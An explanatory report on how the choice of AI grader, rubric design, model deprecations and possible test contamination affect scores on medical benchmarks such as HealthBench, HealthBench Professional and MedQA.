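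The overall score is the average across all conversations, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open medical models on HealthBench Hard. All five scored 0, the minimum, so the test could not show which was best.

Even an empty reply doesn't always score 0. In the study by Flathers and colleagues, two Claude models refused a total of 13 requests. The researchers graded the blank replies like any others, and the scores ranged from −0.34 to 0.15. A blank reply can lose points for an omission, and it can presumably also gain points from a criterion that rewards leaving something out.

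### How far a new grader moves the score

HealthBench includes a set of physicians' verdicts, so researchers can check any grader against them. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Ant Group, did this for GPT-4.1 and a range of open-weight models in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*. They also had three of the graders mark answers to HealthBench Hard from Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B, which was itself one of the three.

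| Grader | Agreement with physicians (macro F1) | Score given to Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 0.709 | 0.147 |
| **Kimi-K2-Instruct** | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| **Qwen3-235B-Instruct** | 0.681 | – |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 0.670 | 0.288 |

GPT-4.1's grades agreed most closely with the physicians', but not by much. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was only 0.016 lower on agreement but gave Qwen3-32B a score 70% higher than GPT-4.1 did. When Qwen3-32B graded its own answers, its score was almost twice the one GPT-4.1 gave it.

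Graders with similar macro F1 can give very different scores because macro F1 combines two kinds of error, marking an unmet criterion as met and marking a met one as unmet. It doesn't show which error a grader makes more often, and the score depends heavily on that. Ye and colleagues conclude that weaker graders tend to give higher scores. On a hard test most replies fail most of the criteria, so false "met" verdicts accumulate, as GPT-4's false "yes" labels did in the patient interviews.

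The formula from those interviews gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Two hypothetical graders both correctly mark 90% of the criteria a reply meets. The strict grader also correctly marks 95% of the criteria the reply fails, and the lenient one only 80%. For simplicity, every criterion is positive and worth the same.

| True share of criteria met | Strict grader | Lenient grader | Difference |
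|---|---|---|---|
| **15%** | 17.8% | 30.5% | 12.8 points |
| **60%** | 56.0% | 62.0% | 6.0 points |

The lenient grader raises the weak system's score by twice as much as the strong system's, which narrows the gap between them from 38.3 points to 31.5. Adding a fixed number of points to one grader's scores therefore won't convert them into the other's.

Something like this pattern appears in the results that Wang and colleagues published when they were looking for a cheaper grader. They list total scores on HealthBench Hard, out of 100, for several sets of answers:

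| Answers from | GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | "Reference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baichuan-M2** | 34.5 | 29.4 | 34.7 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 13.2 | – | 27.4 |
| **Qwen3-30B-Instruct** | 13.1 | 13.1 | 27.9 |
| **Qwen3-4B-Instruct** | 7.0 | 8.1 | 24.4 |
| **Qwen3-4B-Thinking** | 5.2 | 10.6 | – |

The table's last column mixes scores from a permissive grader that the team ran itself with scores that others had reported, where either was available, and doesn't mark which is which. The difference between Qwen3-4B-Instruct's two scores, 7.0 and 24.4, therefore shouldn't be cited as the measured effect of replacing GPT-4.1 with a particular grader, though the 24.4 fits what Ye's team found. That score may well come from Qwen2.5-72B, which Wang and colleagues call notably lenient. The 34.7 for Baichuan-M2, a Chinese medical model, is so close to GPT-4.1's 34.5 that it looks like a published result.

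The middle column, with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, gives a cleaner comparison with GPT-4.1. Switching to GPT-OSS-120B doubled one weak model's score, left Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score unchanged, and lowered the score of Baichuan-M2, the strongest model, by five points. Baichuan-M2's lead over Qwen3-30B-Instruct fell from 21.4 points to 16.3.

Flathers and colleagues ran the most careful comparison. They collected one answer from each of 20 models to each of their 610 mental-health conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then marked the same stored answers using OpenAI's prompt, so any difference between their scores comes from the graders.

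| Answers from | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kimi K2.6** | 0.600 | 0.695 | 0.586 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.598 | 0.689 | 0.585 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 0.598 | 0.680 | 0.582 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 0.497 | 0.613 | 0.490 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 0.483 | 0.592 | 0.462 |
| **Mistral Small** | 0.318 | 0.453 | 0.317 |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 0.125 | 0.273 | 0.129 |

Averaged over all 20 models, Gemini as grader gave scores 0.109 higher than GPT-4.1 did, and Haiku gave scores 0.013 lower. The gap between Gemini and GPT-4.1 was larger for weaker models, at 0.148 for GPT-3.5 Turbo compared with 0.082 for Claude Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5 scores higher under Gemini than any of the 20 models does under GPT-4.1, including models that beat it by 0.1 when the grader is the same.

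A team can make a mediocre system look excellent if it saves money by grading that system with a lenient open-weight model, then copies its competitors' scores from papers that used GPT-4.1. Qwen3-32B scores 0.288 when it grades its own answers, which is close to the 0.32 that OpenAI's o3 scores under GPT-4.1. Qwen3-32B scores less than half as much as o3 when GPT-4.1 grades both.

### Rankings

Changing the grader affects the order of the systems much less than their scores. Flathers and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs two graders put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The 20 systems make 190 pairs. GPT-4.1 and Gemini had a tau of 0.947, or 185 pairs in the same order and five in opposite orders. GPT-4.1 and Haiku put six pairs in opposite orders, and Haiku and Gemini seven.

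The reversals involved models with nearly equal scores. All three graders ranked Kimi K2.6 first and GPT-3.5 Turbo last. The top five models were so close that the study treats them as tied, so Kimi's first place is weak evidence that it is better than the other four.

*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026), from the US company Optum, reached a similar result while studying a different question. The team condensed a set of HealthBench rubrics into 29 general criteria and put the relevant ones into a model's prompt before it answered. To check whether the apparent benefit depended on the grader, they had both GPT-4.1 and o3 mark GPT-5's answers to HealthBench's health-data tasks, such as turning a doctor's rough notes into a structured record.

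| | GPT-4.1: without → with | o3: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 0.644 → 0.686 | 0.650 → 0.688 |
| **Completeness** | 0.573 → 0.593 | 0.565 → 0.591 |
| **Communication** | 0.542 → 0.652 | 0.542 → 0.664 |
| **Context awareness** | 0.225 → 0.497 | 0.223 → 0.491 |
| **Following instructions** | 0.737 → 0.776 | 0.746 → 0.781 |

Every score rose under both graders, and the two graders never differed by more than 0.012, so here the levels match as well as the direction of change. But both graders are OpenAI models. If they share a systematic error, perhaps because they were trained on much of the same data, this comparison would not reveal it. The three-company panel is better evidence on that point.

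Rankings can still change with the grader, though. In the table by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scores higher than Qwen3-4B-Thinking under GPT-4.1 (7.0 to 5.2) but lower under GPT-OSS-120B (8.1 to 10.6). The two are versions of one small model, and the Thinking version writes out its reasoning before it answers. The gaps are small and the table gives no confidence intervals. Still, switching to GPT-OSS-120B about doubled the Thinking version's score and raised the Instruct version's by only 1.1 points, so the grader was not equally lenient with both. Fiedler found a worse case of the same problem with Mistral Large and the biology questions.

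Changing the grader is therefore unlikely to reorder systems whose scores are far apart, but it may well determine which of two close systems ranks higher. Published comparisons are often this close. If a new system beats the previous best by two points under one grader, its lead is no larger than those that were reversed here when the grader changed.

### Whether GPT-4.1 favours OpenAI's models

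OpenAI's models both grade HealthBench answers and are tested on the benchmark, which raises the concern of self-preference, a grader's tendency to overrate its own answers or those of related models. In the scores from Flathers and colleagues, Gemini's preference for Google's models is indistinguishable from zero. Gemini gave those models 0.122 more than the other two graders did, but it also gave all 20 models about 0.116 more on average. Subtracting this general leniency leaves a difference of 0.006.

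By contrast, GPT-4.1 scored OpenAI's models 0.044 lower than the other graders did. But it scored models about 0.048 lower overall, so the estimated advantage for OpenAI's models is 0.004 after adjusting for this difference (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.014). An advantage of more than about 0.014 is therefore unlikely on these conversations. An advantage of that size could reorder the tied models at the top but would change little else in the ranking.

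This is good news for users of HealthBench, but the method can detect only favouritism that the other graders don't share. If all three graders overrate a writing style that OpenAI's models use, the bias cancels out. Flathers and colleagues call their evidence on graders suggestive because it comes from three graders in one specialty.

### Errors that the criteria do not cover

Graders can also agree with each other and all miss the same mistake. To test this, Farrow and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, had o3 answer 500 HealthBench conversations, then had another model insert one medical error into each answer and leave the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included a wrong dose, an invented study and advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care. A program checked that each edit was small, and a third model checked that the error was present and could affect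 a patient's care.

Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, then looked at 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers for each answer. In 80.3% of their reviews, they said the change could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

GPT-4.1 marked each original answer and its altered copy separately. A useful score should be lower for the copy. It was lower in 31.1% of pairs, identical in 57.7%, and higher in 11.2%. The results varied greatly with the type of error:

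| Error | Altered answer scored lower | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failing to send the patient for care** | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| **Wrong treatment** | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% |
| **Wrong diagnosis** | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% |
| **Wrong dose** | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
| **Invented evidence** | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% |

The reviewers all agreed that the wrong doses they saw could change a patient's treatment, but in four out of five cases a wrong dose did not lower the answer's score. Invented evidence raised the score almost as often as it lowered it.

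Some of this could have been due to GPT-4.1, so Farrow and colleagues repeated the grading with two other models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2. They used a second set of 2,039 pairs, in which a different model had inserted the errors. GPT-4.1 gave both answers the same score in 59.9% of these pairs. Identical scores were also the most common outcome with each of the other two graders. The graders differed most on criteria worded in general terms.

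The rubrics are the main cause, because the physicians wrote them without knowing which mistakes a future model would make. A reply that recommends ten times the right dose of paracetamol still meets the criterion "recommends paracetamol", so a grader that follows its instructions will return "true". A general criterion for accuracy should in theory catch the overdose, but only if the grader can identify the right dose and detect the error. In practice, the general criteria separated good answers from altered ones less well than the specific criteria did.

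In a separate experiment, the same team varied both the rubric and the grader on 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions. With a single general rubric for every question, the results depended heavily on which of three models did the grading. With rubrics that spelled out the expected facts, the three models' results were much closer. HealthBench rankings probably hold up when the grader changes partly because many of the benchmark's criteria name something specific to look for. Graders can also agree closely because a rubric is narrow, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answers are safe.

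These errors were planted, and o3's original answers may have contained other mistakes, so the proportions don't measure how often real errors go undetected. There seems to be no easy remedy. When Farrow and colleagues used a search engine to check the claims in 380 of the tied pairs, they caught most of the planted errors but also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers.

### The case for staying with GPT-4.1

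The variation in scores is a reason to use the same grader everywhere. If switching from GPT-4.1 to Kimi K2 raises a score by 70%, papers with different graders can't be compared, while papers that all use GPT-4.1 at least share a standard. Even teams that prefer open-weight graders accept this. Ye and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used open models during training and development, largely because of the cost of OpenAI's service, but returned to GPT-4.1 for their main results.

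GPT-4.1 is also the best validated of the graders that Ye's team tested. OpenAI compared its judgments with those of physicians on 60,896 examples. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of the test's seven themes, such as emergency referrals and global health. It ranked in the top half of physicians in six themes and never in the bottom third. No comparable evidence exists for most of the graders used in medical research.

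The snapshot has also been fairly steady. Flathers and colleagues repeated OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4.1 on all 1,000 conversations of HealthBench Hard, with GPT-4.1 as grader and OpenAI's own settings. They published a score of 0.157 in August 2026, 15 months after OpenAI published 0.16. This single score shows no sign of the swings found in the heart patients' interviews, but changes in individual verdicts can cancel out in an average, as they did in GPT-4's overall agreement on those interviews.

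Evaluations that use the same grader can still produce different scores. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on HealthBench Hard with GPT-4.1 as the grader, and got 13.2 out of 100, while the other two evaluations got about 16. They do not explain the gap. They capped answers at 4,096 tokens, while the Boston team allowed 8,192 in its main comparison, so the way a team collects answers may also affect the score. The gap of nearly three points is larger than some of the improvements that papers report.

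The lead in agreement is also small, at 0.016. All the graders in the comparison by Ye and colleagues used OpenAI's prompt, and a prompt written for Kimi K2 might close the gap. A macro F1 of 0.709 is modest in any case. The grader in the earlier worked example scored 0.66 even though it missed two-thirds of the bad answers.

The field needs an anchor that stays the same and that everyone uses. An open-weight model could also fill this role, whereas GPT-4.1 can do so only as long as OpenAI keeps selling access to the snapshot. The obstacle to switching is that a new grader's scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless someone grades the old answers again. Flathers and colleagues have made that possible for their 20 models by releasing all the answers along with the grades.

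A replacement would have to be good, and size seems to help. Wang and colleagues compared five open-weight graders with GPT-4.1 on about 2,400 criteria that a model had written for 200 medical dialogues. GPT-OSS-120B had a kappa of 0.65 with GPT-4.1, and the smallest, Qwen3-4B, only 0.24. On the 60 dialogues where graders had disagreed most, GPT-OSS-120B had a kappa of 0.58 with a physician, which is respectable for hard cases, though one physician is a slender standard. (The paper also gives the whole panel a Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, of 0.999. That can hardly be right, since the average kappa between pairs of graders was 0.44 and the two measures should be similar on verdicts of this kind.)

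### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI has moved to a different grader. In April 2026 it released HealthBench Professional, a test of the work that clinicians ask AI systems to do. Its 525 tasks come from 190 physicians in more than 50 countries. They involve advising on a patient's diagnosis or treatment, writing documents such as clinical notes, or summarizing the medical evidence. According to Farrow and colleagues, OpenAI grades the answers with GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort.

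Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before giving its verdict, belongs in the description of a grader as much as the model's name does. Ye and colleagues found that switching off reasoning in one large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lowered its macro F1 against physicians by 0.055, more than three times the gap between GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2. A team that ran GPT-5.4 at high effort would in effect be using a different grader.

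OpenAI also adjusts scores on the new test for answer length. It may do this because the older test, HealthBench, tends to favour longer answers. Most of the points on a HealthBench rubric are for including something, so a longer answer has more chances to earn them, and it loses points for the extra words only if a criterion penalises them. When Ye's team trained Qwen3-32B to score well on HealthBench rubrics, its answers grew until they reached the maximum length allowed. They became more complete, but also less concise and harder to read. However, a model trained by Yang and colleagues scored better after training even though its answers were about half as long, averaging 364 tokens instead of 683.

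With the adjustment, a system can outscore a wordier rival that gives the same advice and would have beaten it on the original HealthBench. So anyone comparing two published results on the new test needs to check that both include the adjustment.

HealthBench Professional also has shorter rubrics, with an average of 2.16 criteria per task against 11.45 for the HealthBench conversations that Farrow's team sampled. One mistaken verdict moves a task's score by half the available points if there are two equally weighted criteria, but by only an eleventh if there are 11. Short rubrics also leave more of the answer unexamined. When Farrow and colleagues planted errors in answers to HealthBench Professional, the score stayed the same in 89.2% of pairs and fell in only 7.0%. They think the short rubrics are a likely reason. Because the tasks and the grader changed together, they can't tell from this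 experiment how much each contributed.

For these reasons, a score of 0.50 on HealthBench Professional is not comparable to a score of 0.50 on HealthBench. If a company reported a HealthBench Professional score for this year's model and a HealthBench score for last year's, the two scores would not show whether the model had improved. To measure the effect of the new grader alone, researchers would have to run GPT-5.4, at the same low effort and without the length adjustment, on stored answers that GPT-4.1 has already graded.

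## The shutdown of GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

OpenAI will end programmers' access to GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, after which the model can no longer serve as HealthBench's common standard. GPT-4o mini and the two remaining dated snapshots of GPT-4o will shut down the same day. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the three most common graders in the May review by Li and colleagues.

### Dates and notice periods

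The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, which the company updates when it announces shutdowns. The last column shows time from the date in the snapshot's name.

| Snapshot | Notice | Shutdown | Age at shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-4-0314** | 26 September 2025 | 26 March 2026 | 36 months |
| **gpt-4-0613** | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| **gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09** | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 30 months |
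| **gpt-4o-2024-05-13** | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 29 months |
| **o3-2025-04-16** | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| **gpt-5-2025-08-07** | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| **gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18** | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 30 months |
| **gpt-4o-2024-08-06** | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| **gpt-4o-2024-11-20** | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 26 months |
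| **gpt-4.1-2025-04-14** | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |

The October shutdowns seem to have gone ahead, since OpenAI no longer lists them as upcoming. But its records are not always clear. It listed the GPT-4 preview model gpt-4-1106-preview under both the March and October shutdowns.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, but it may give less if safety or compliance requires it. GPT-4, o3, GPT-5 and the first GPT-4o snapshot got the full six months. The later GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 got three, and OpenAI gives no reason. That leaves a research team three months to choose a new grader, check it against clinicians and decide what to do about its old results.

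Defenders of closed graders can reply that a snapshot only has to last long enough for one team to finish a study and others to check it. The first GPT-4 snapshots lasted three years or more, which is probably long enough. The 2025 models in the table last 16 to 21 months. If a team had used GPT-4.1 on the day of its release and published a year later, other researchers would have had nine months to repeat the grading.

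OpenAI recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as replacements for gpt-4-0314, but both will also have closed within ten months of that model's closure. It now recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1.

OpenAI has also set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its Evals platform, where customers could run graders, and for the reusable prompts they could store on its service. A team that kept its only copy of a grading prompt there could lose it while the grader is still available.

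### Azure, ChatGPT and dedicated capacity

Microsoft retires the same models on a different schedule on Azure, its cloud service. It had scheduled GPT-4.1 to shut down there on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's date. On Azure Government, the version for US public bodies, Microsoft listed the model until 14 October 2027. OpenAI (2026) had already removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. One confused customer asked on the Microsoft Learn (2026) forum whether the ChatGPT shutdown also applied to Azure, which it did not.

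Azure's notice rules differ too. In 2025, Microsoft promised to keep a generally available model for at least a year after launch and to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring it. Microsoft can retire a model sooner if the model has security or compliance problems.

According to the technical site Private DevOps, on the shutdown date Azure automatically upgrades standard GPT-4o deployments to a newer model, while deployments with reserved capacity, or with upgrades switched off, return an error. The error is safer for research, because after an automatic upgrade the same grading program may keep running with a different model as the grader, and the team may not notice.

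OpenAI says developers can in some cases keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity with its sales team. This could let the owner of a large benchmark go on grading new systems for everyone. It would help less with checking a published result, because each team that wanted to repeat the grading independently would need the same arrangement. Reserved capacity on Azure would not keep a model available, since Private DevOps reports that Microsoft will not extend its shutdown dates.

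OpenAI can also bring a model back. It restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after some paying users complained about its removal in 2025, then retired it again when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Researchers who need an old model for grading are probably a much smaller group.

### A 2025 study after the shutdown

Suppose a hospital team compared three chatbots in autumn 2025. It asked each one 400 questions from patients and had GPT-4.1 mark every answer against ten equally weighted criteria, for a total of 12,000 verdicts. Chatbot A met 58% of the criteria, B 50% and C 34%. In March 2027 a second team wants to know whether its new chatbot, D, is better than A.

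CPC-Bench, a test in which a model reads a patient's symptoms and ranks the likely diagnoses, uses GPT-4.1 as its judge, according to *More Robust Medical Diagnoses*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The researchers who built CPC-Bench also built Dr. CaBot, a diagnostic system that runs on o3. After 14 January, OpenAI's ordinary service will offer neither GPT-4.1 nor o3.

If the hospital team saved its verdicts, anyone can still recalculate the scores and confidence intervals, give urgent warnings more weight, or drop a criterion that turns out to be badly worded. None of this is possible with only the three averages.

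If a team kept the answers and the grader's verdicts together, doctors can also re-mark the answers after the grader has been shut down. At 30 seconds a verdict, a random sample of 600 would take one doctor five hours. Comparing the doctor's verdicts with GPT-4.1's on the same criteria gives the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which the team can use to correct its published rates.

But nobody can have GPT-4.1 mark D's answers, try a clearer prompt on it, add an eleventh criterion, or plant errors in the answers to test whether it detects them, as Farrow and colleagues did. If the team ran the grader only once, nobody will find out how many of its 12,000 verdicts would have changed on a second run.

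The second team's best option is to pick another grader and have it mark D's answers together with the saved answers from A, B and C. That compares all four chatbots by the same standard, although the scores won't match those in the 2025 paper. Asking chatbot A the questions again is not a safe substitute for using its saved answers, because A's owner may have changed or withdrawn it too.

Supporters of model graders fairly point out that human panels have a similar weakness. If five doctors had marked the answers in 2025, a team repeating the study in 2027 could hardly count on getting the same five, and even the same doctors wouldn't give exactly the same marks. While GPT-4.1 is available, it is easier to consult again than any panel.

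The second team doesn't need the same five doctors, though. It can recruit others with similar training, and the disagreements within the first panel show roughly how much the marks depend on who gives them. A replacement for GPT-4.1 is harder to find. Kimi K2, for example, agreed with physicians almost as well but was much more lenient. A new panel of doctors might also be stricter than the old one, so with either kind of grader, it helps if the old and new graders mark some of the same answers.

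### Bridging an old grader and a new one

Researchers can do this deliberately, in a bridging study, while both graders are still available. Both graders mark the same stored answers, and the researchers work out a formula that converts one grader's scores into the other's. Medical laboratories do much the same when they replace an analyser, running the same blood samples on both machines. OpenAI similarly advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare the outputs before switching.

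A bridge is most useful when a team has lost an old system's answers and has only the score, because a team that still has the answers can grade them again.

The HealthBench scores from Flathers and colleagues show how well a bridge can work. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both marked mental-health answers from Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-4.1, Mistral Small and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The straight line that best fits those six pairs of scores is:

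GPT-4.1's score = 1.149 × Gemini's score − 0.194

Suppose Claude Sonnet 5 had come out after GPT-4.1 was shut down, so that only Gemini could grade it. Gemini gave it 0.613, which the formula converts to 0.510. GPT-4.1 actually gave it 0.497, so the converted score is off by 0.013, compared with 0.116 for the unconverted score. The conversion is accurate enough to place a system roughly among its rivals, but it can't separate the models at the top of the list, whose scores are less than 0.013 apart.

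The systems in the bridge should cover the whole range of quality. A line through only the two weakest of the six, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral Small, would predict a score of 0.561 for Claude Opus 5, but GPT-4.1 gave it 0.598. New systems are usually better than old ones, so a bridge built on 2025 chatbots is least reliable for the systems whose scores people will want to convert. Anyone who builds a bridge before January should include the strongest systems available now.

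A bridge between graders also needs enough verdicts. Suppose that in 10% of all verdicts the new grader passes a criterion that GPT-4.1 failed, and in 5% it fails one that GPT-4.1 passed. The new grader's score is then 5 points higher. The 95% confidence interval for that gap is about ±3.8 points with a sample of 400 verdicts, and ±1.2 with all 4,000 for one chatbot. The true intervals are somewhat wider, because the ten verdicts on each answer are not independent. This comparison needs no doctors, so the larger sample costs only the grading fees.

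Converting new scores to the old scale cannot make that scale more valid. If GPT-4.1 overlooked wrong doses, the converted scores will carry the same error, because they estimate the scores GPT-4.1 would have given. It may then be better to abandon the old scale and have doctors validate the new grader.

The formula also assumes that the two graders differ in the same way on every system. In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B did not differ in the same way on the two small Qwen models. A formula based on one model would have converted the other's scores incorrectly, and nobody could have discovered the mistake after the shutdown. For the same reason, a formula based on mental-health conversations may not hold for discharge summaries or for answers in another language.

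If the new grader is also a closed model, its shutdown will require another bridge, and the uncertainty grows with each one. Three bridges, each with an independent uncertainty of ±1.2 points, give a combined uncertainty of about ±2.1 points. A team that moved from gpt-4-0314 to GPT-4.1 in March 2026, as OpenAI suggested, will need a second bridge less than ten months later. Bridging to an open-weight grader would avoid this, if a good enough one exists for the task.

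### The judge in Microsoft's diagnosis study

In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), names o3 as the judge.

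The test consists of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The system or doctor being tested sees a short summary, then asks questions and orders tests. A second model, the gatekeeper, looks up the results in the case file. When the system commits to a diagnosis, the judge scores it from 1 to 5 against the published one. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

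Nori and colleagues had Microsoft's own physicians independently mark 112 of the diagnoses, half from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and half from doctors. Kappa between the physicians and the judge, o3, was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. The physicians disagreed with o3 on only five diagnoses, and thought four of those had been marked too strictly.

The Science figures may come from a different judge. The headline result had changed since the earlier version, in which MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as the doctors, so Microsoft evidently redid at least part of the evaluation. On the *SDBench* website, Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe the gatekeeper and judge as "fixed by the chosen configuration" but do not name either model. They publish the prompts and code, so other teams can give the same instructions to another model.

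If the judge was still o3, programmers can call it through OpenAI's ordinary service only until 11 December 2026, less than two months after the paper came out. The gatekeeper in the 2025 version was o4-mini, which OpenAI had scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026, the date of Revell's report.

Losing the gatekeeper makes this test harder to preserve than the hospital team's study. When someone orders a test that the original case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result. A different gatekeeper might invent a different result and lead the system towards another diagnosis, so converting scores between the old and new judges would not be enough to compare a new system with earlier ones. Nori and colleagues had physicians check 508 of o4-mini's replies. The physicians flagged eight as potentially problematic but found none that gave the diagnosis away. Someone would have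 to repeat that check for a replacement gatekeeper.

Doctors can still re-mark the saved diagnoses, which are short and can be compared with a published answer. The main result would very likely hold. In the 2025 version, MAI-DxO got about 80% of cases right and the doctors 20%, and a judge whose marks differ from physicians' on five diagnoses in 112 can't account for a gap that large. The smaller differences are less certain. MAI-DxO running on o3, with no spending limit, scored 81.9%, and o3 alone scored 78.6%. This ten-case difference was not statistically significant even with the same judge and gatekeeper for both.

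## The dispute over test questions that models may have seen

Researchers can re-mark saved answers years later, but the answers don't show whether the system was trained on the questions. That doubt dominated a public dispute over a study from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, which *Nature Medicine* published on 12 June 2026. The NYU team compared three general-purpose models with two AI tools made for doctors, and the general-purpose models did better on all three tests. OpenEvidence, which makes one of the tools, demanded a retraction.

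OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI both look up medical sources before they answer. OpenEvidence is free to US clinicians and carries advertising. UpToDate Expert AI comes with a subscription to UpToDate, Wolters Kluwer's medical reference work.

### Three tests of the same systems

In December 2025, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues posted the first version of *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, in which they compared the two tools with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 questions from two public tests. For the published version, they replaced these models with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, changed the graders and added a third test.

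The first test used 500 questions from MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4.1 picked out each system's final answer and compared it with the answer key, and a simple program did the same as a check, so the choice of grader hardly matters here.

The second was 500 HealthBench conversations in which the user sends a single message. In the first version, GPT-4.1 was the only grader. In the published version, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each gave a verdict, and the majority verdict was used. These three models were also the ones being tested, so each helped to grade its own answers.

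The third test used 100 questions that NYU clinicians had asked the hospital's private version of GPT during their work. Twelve US physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Each answer received scores from three of them, from 1 to 4, for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The team also included AI Overview, the summary Google shows above its search results.

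The MedQA and HealthBench scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The physicians' ratings come from the *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the reviews and replies that the journal published with the study.

| | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Physicians' rating (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
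| **GPT-5.2** | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| **OpenEvidence** | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| **UpToDate Expert AI** | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| **Google AI Overview** | – | – | 3.27 |

On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500. The gaps on HealthBench are much wider, but they depend on the graders. Each clinical tool has the same MedQA score in both versions of the study, but the tools' HealthBench scores are about 12 and 14 points lower in the published version. The team collected the tools' answers to both tests between September and November 2025 and queried the tools again only for the third test. The new panel therefore probably marked the same answers as GPT-4.1, but more strictly, unless the team also changed how it calculated the score.

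Those dates also put the clinical tools at a disadvantage. The general-purpose models answered three to five months later, in February 2026, and the companies may have improved their clinical tools by then.

All 12 physicians ranked the three general-purpose models above the two clinical tools. They agreed much less about individual answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20. When the team reduced the four-point scale to acceptable or unacceptable, pairs of physicians agreed roughly 78% to 92% of the time, depending on the quality they were rating. A single rating is therefore unreliable, but each system's average is based on 300 ratings. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, at 2.84. The systems did not differ significantly in how often the physicians flagged harmful or invented content.

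### The reviewers' objection and the team's reply

The reviewers' comments led to the physicians' test. One reviewer pointed out in the *Peer Review File* that MedQA and HealthBench were both public and that the team had not checked whether the newer models had trained on them. The same reviewer also objected to using OpenAI's test and grader to evaluate an OpenAI model. This could favour that model "even absent direct data leakage", because one company's ideas of a good answer might have shaped the test, the grader and the model.

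A second reviewer thought the models had very likely seen the test questions. The reviewer added that a public test partly measures how new a model is, since a recent model has had more chances to train on it. General-purpose models benefit more because companies update them faster than specialised ones. The journal's editor then asked the team to resolve the contamination problem and add a blinded evaluation by clinicians.

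The team did not test the models for contamination, but argued that it was unlikely to explain the general-purpose models' lead on the public tests. Those models also led on the clinicians' questions, which the team said had never been public and so could not have been in any model's training data.

This is a good answer to the claim that the general-purpose models won only because they had memorised the tests. It doesn't show how much memorising contributed to the scores. Suppose Gemini was really no better at medicine than OpenEvidence and would have got 89.6% on questions it had never seen, but had memorised a share *m* of MedQA and always got those questions right:

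score = m + (1 − m) × 0.896

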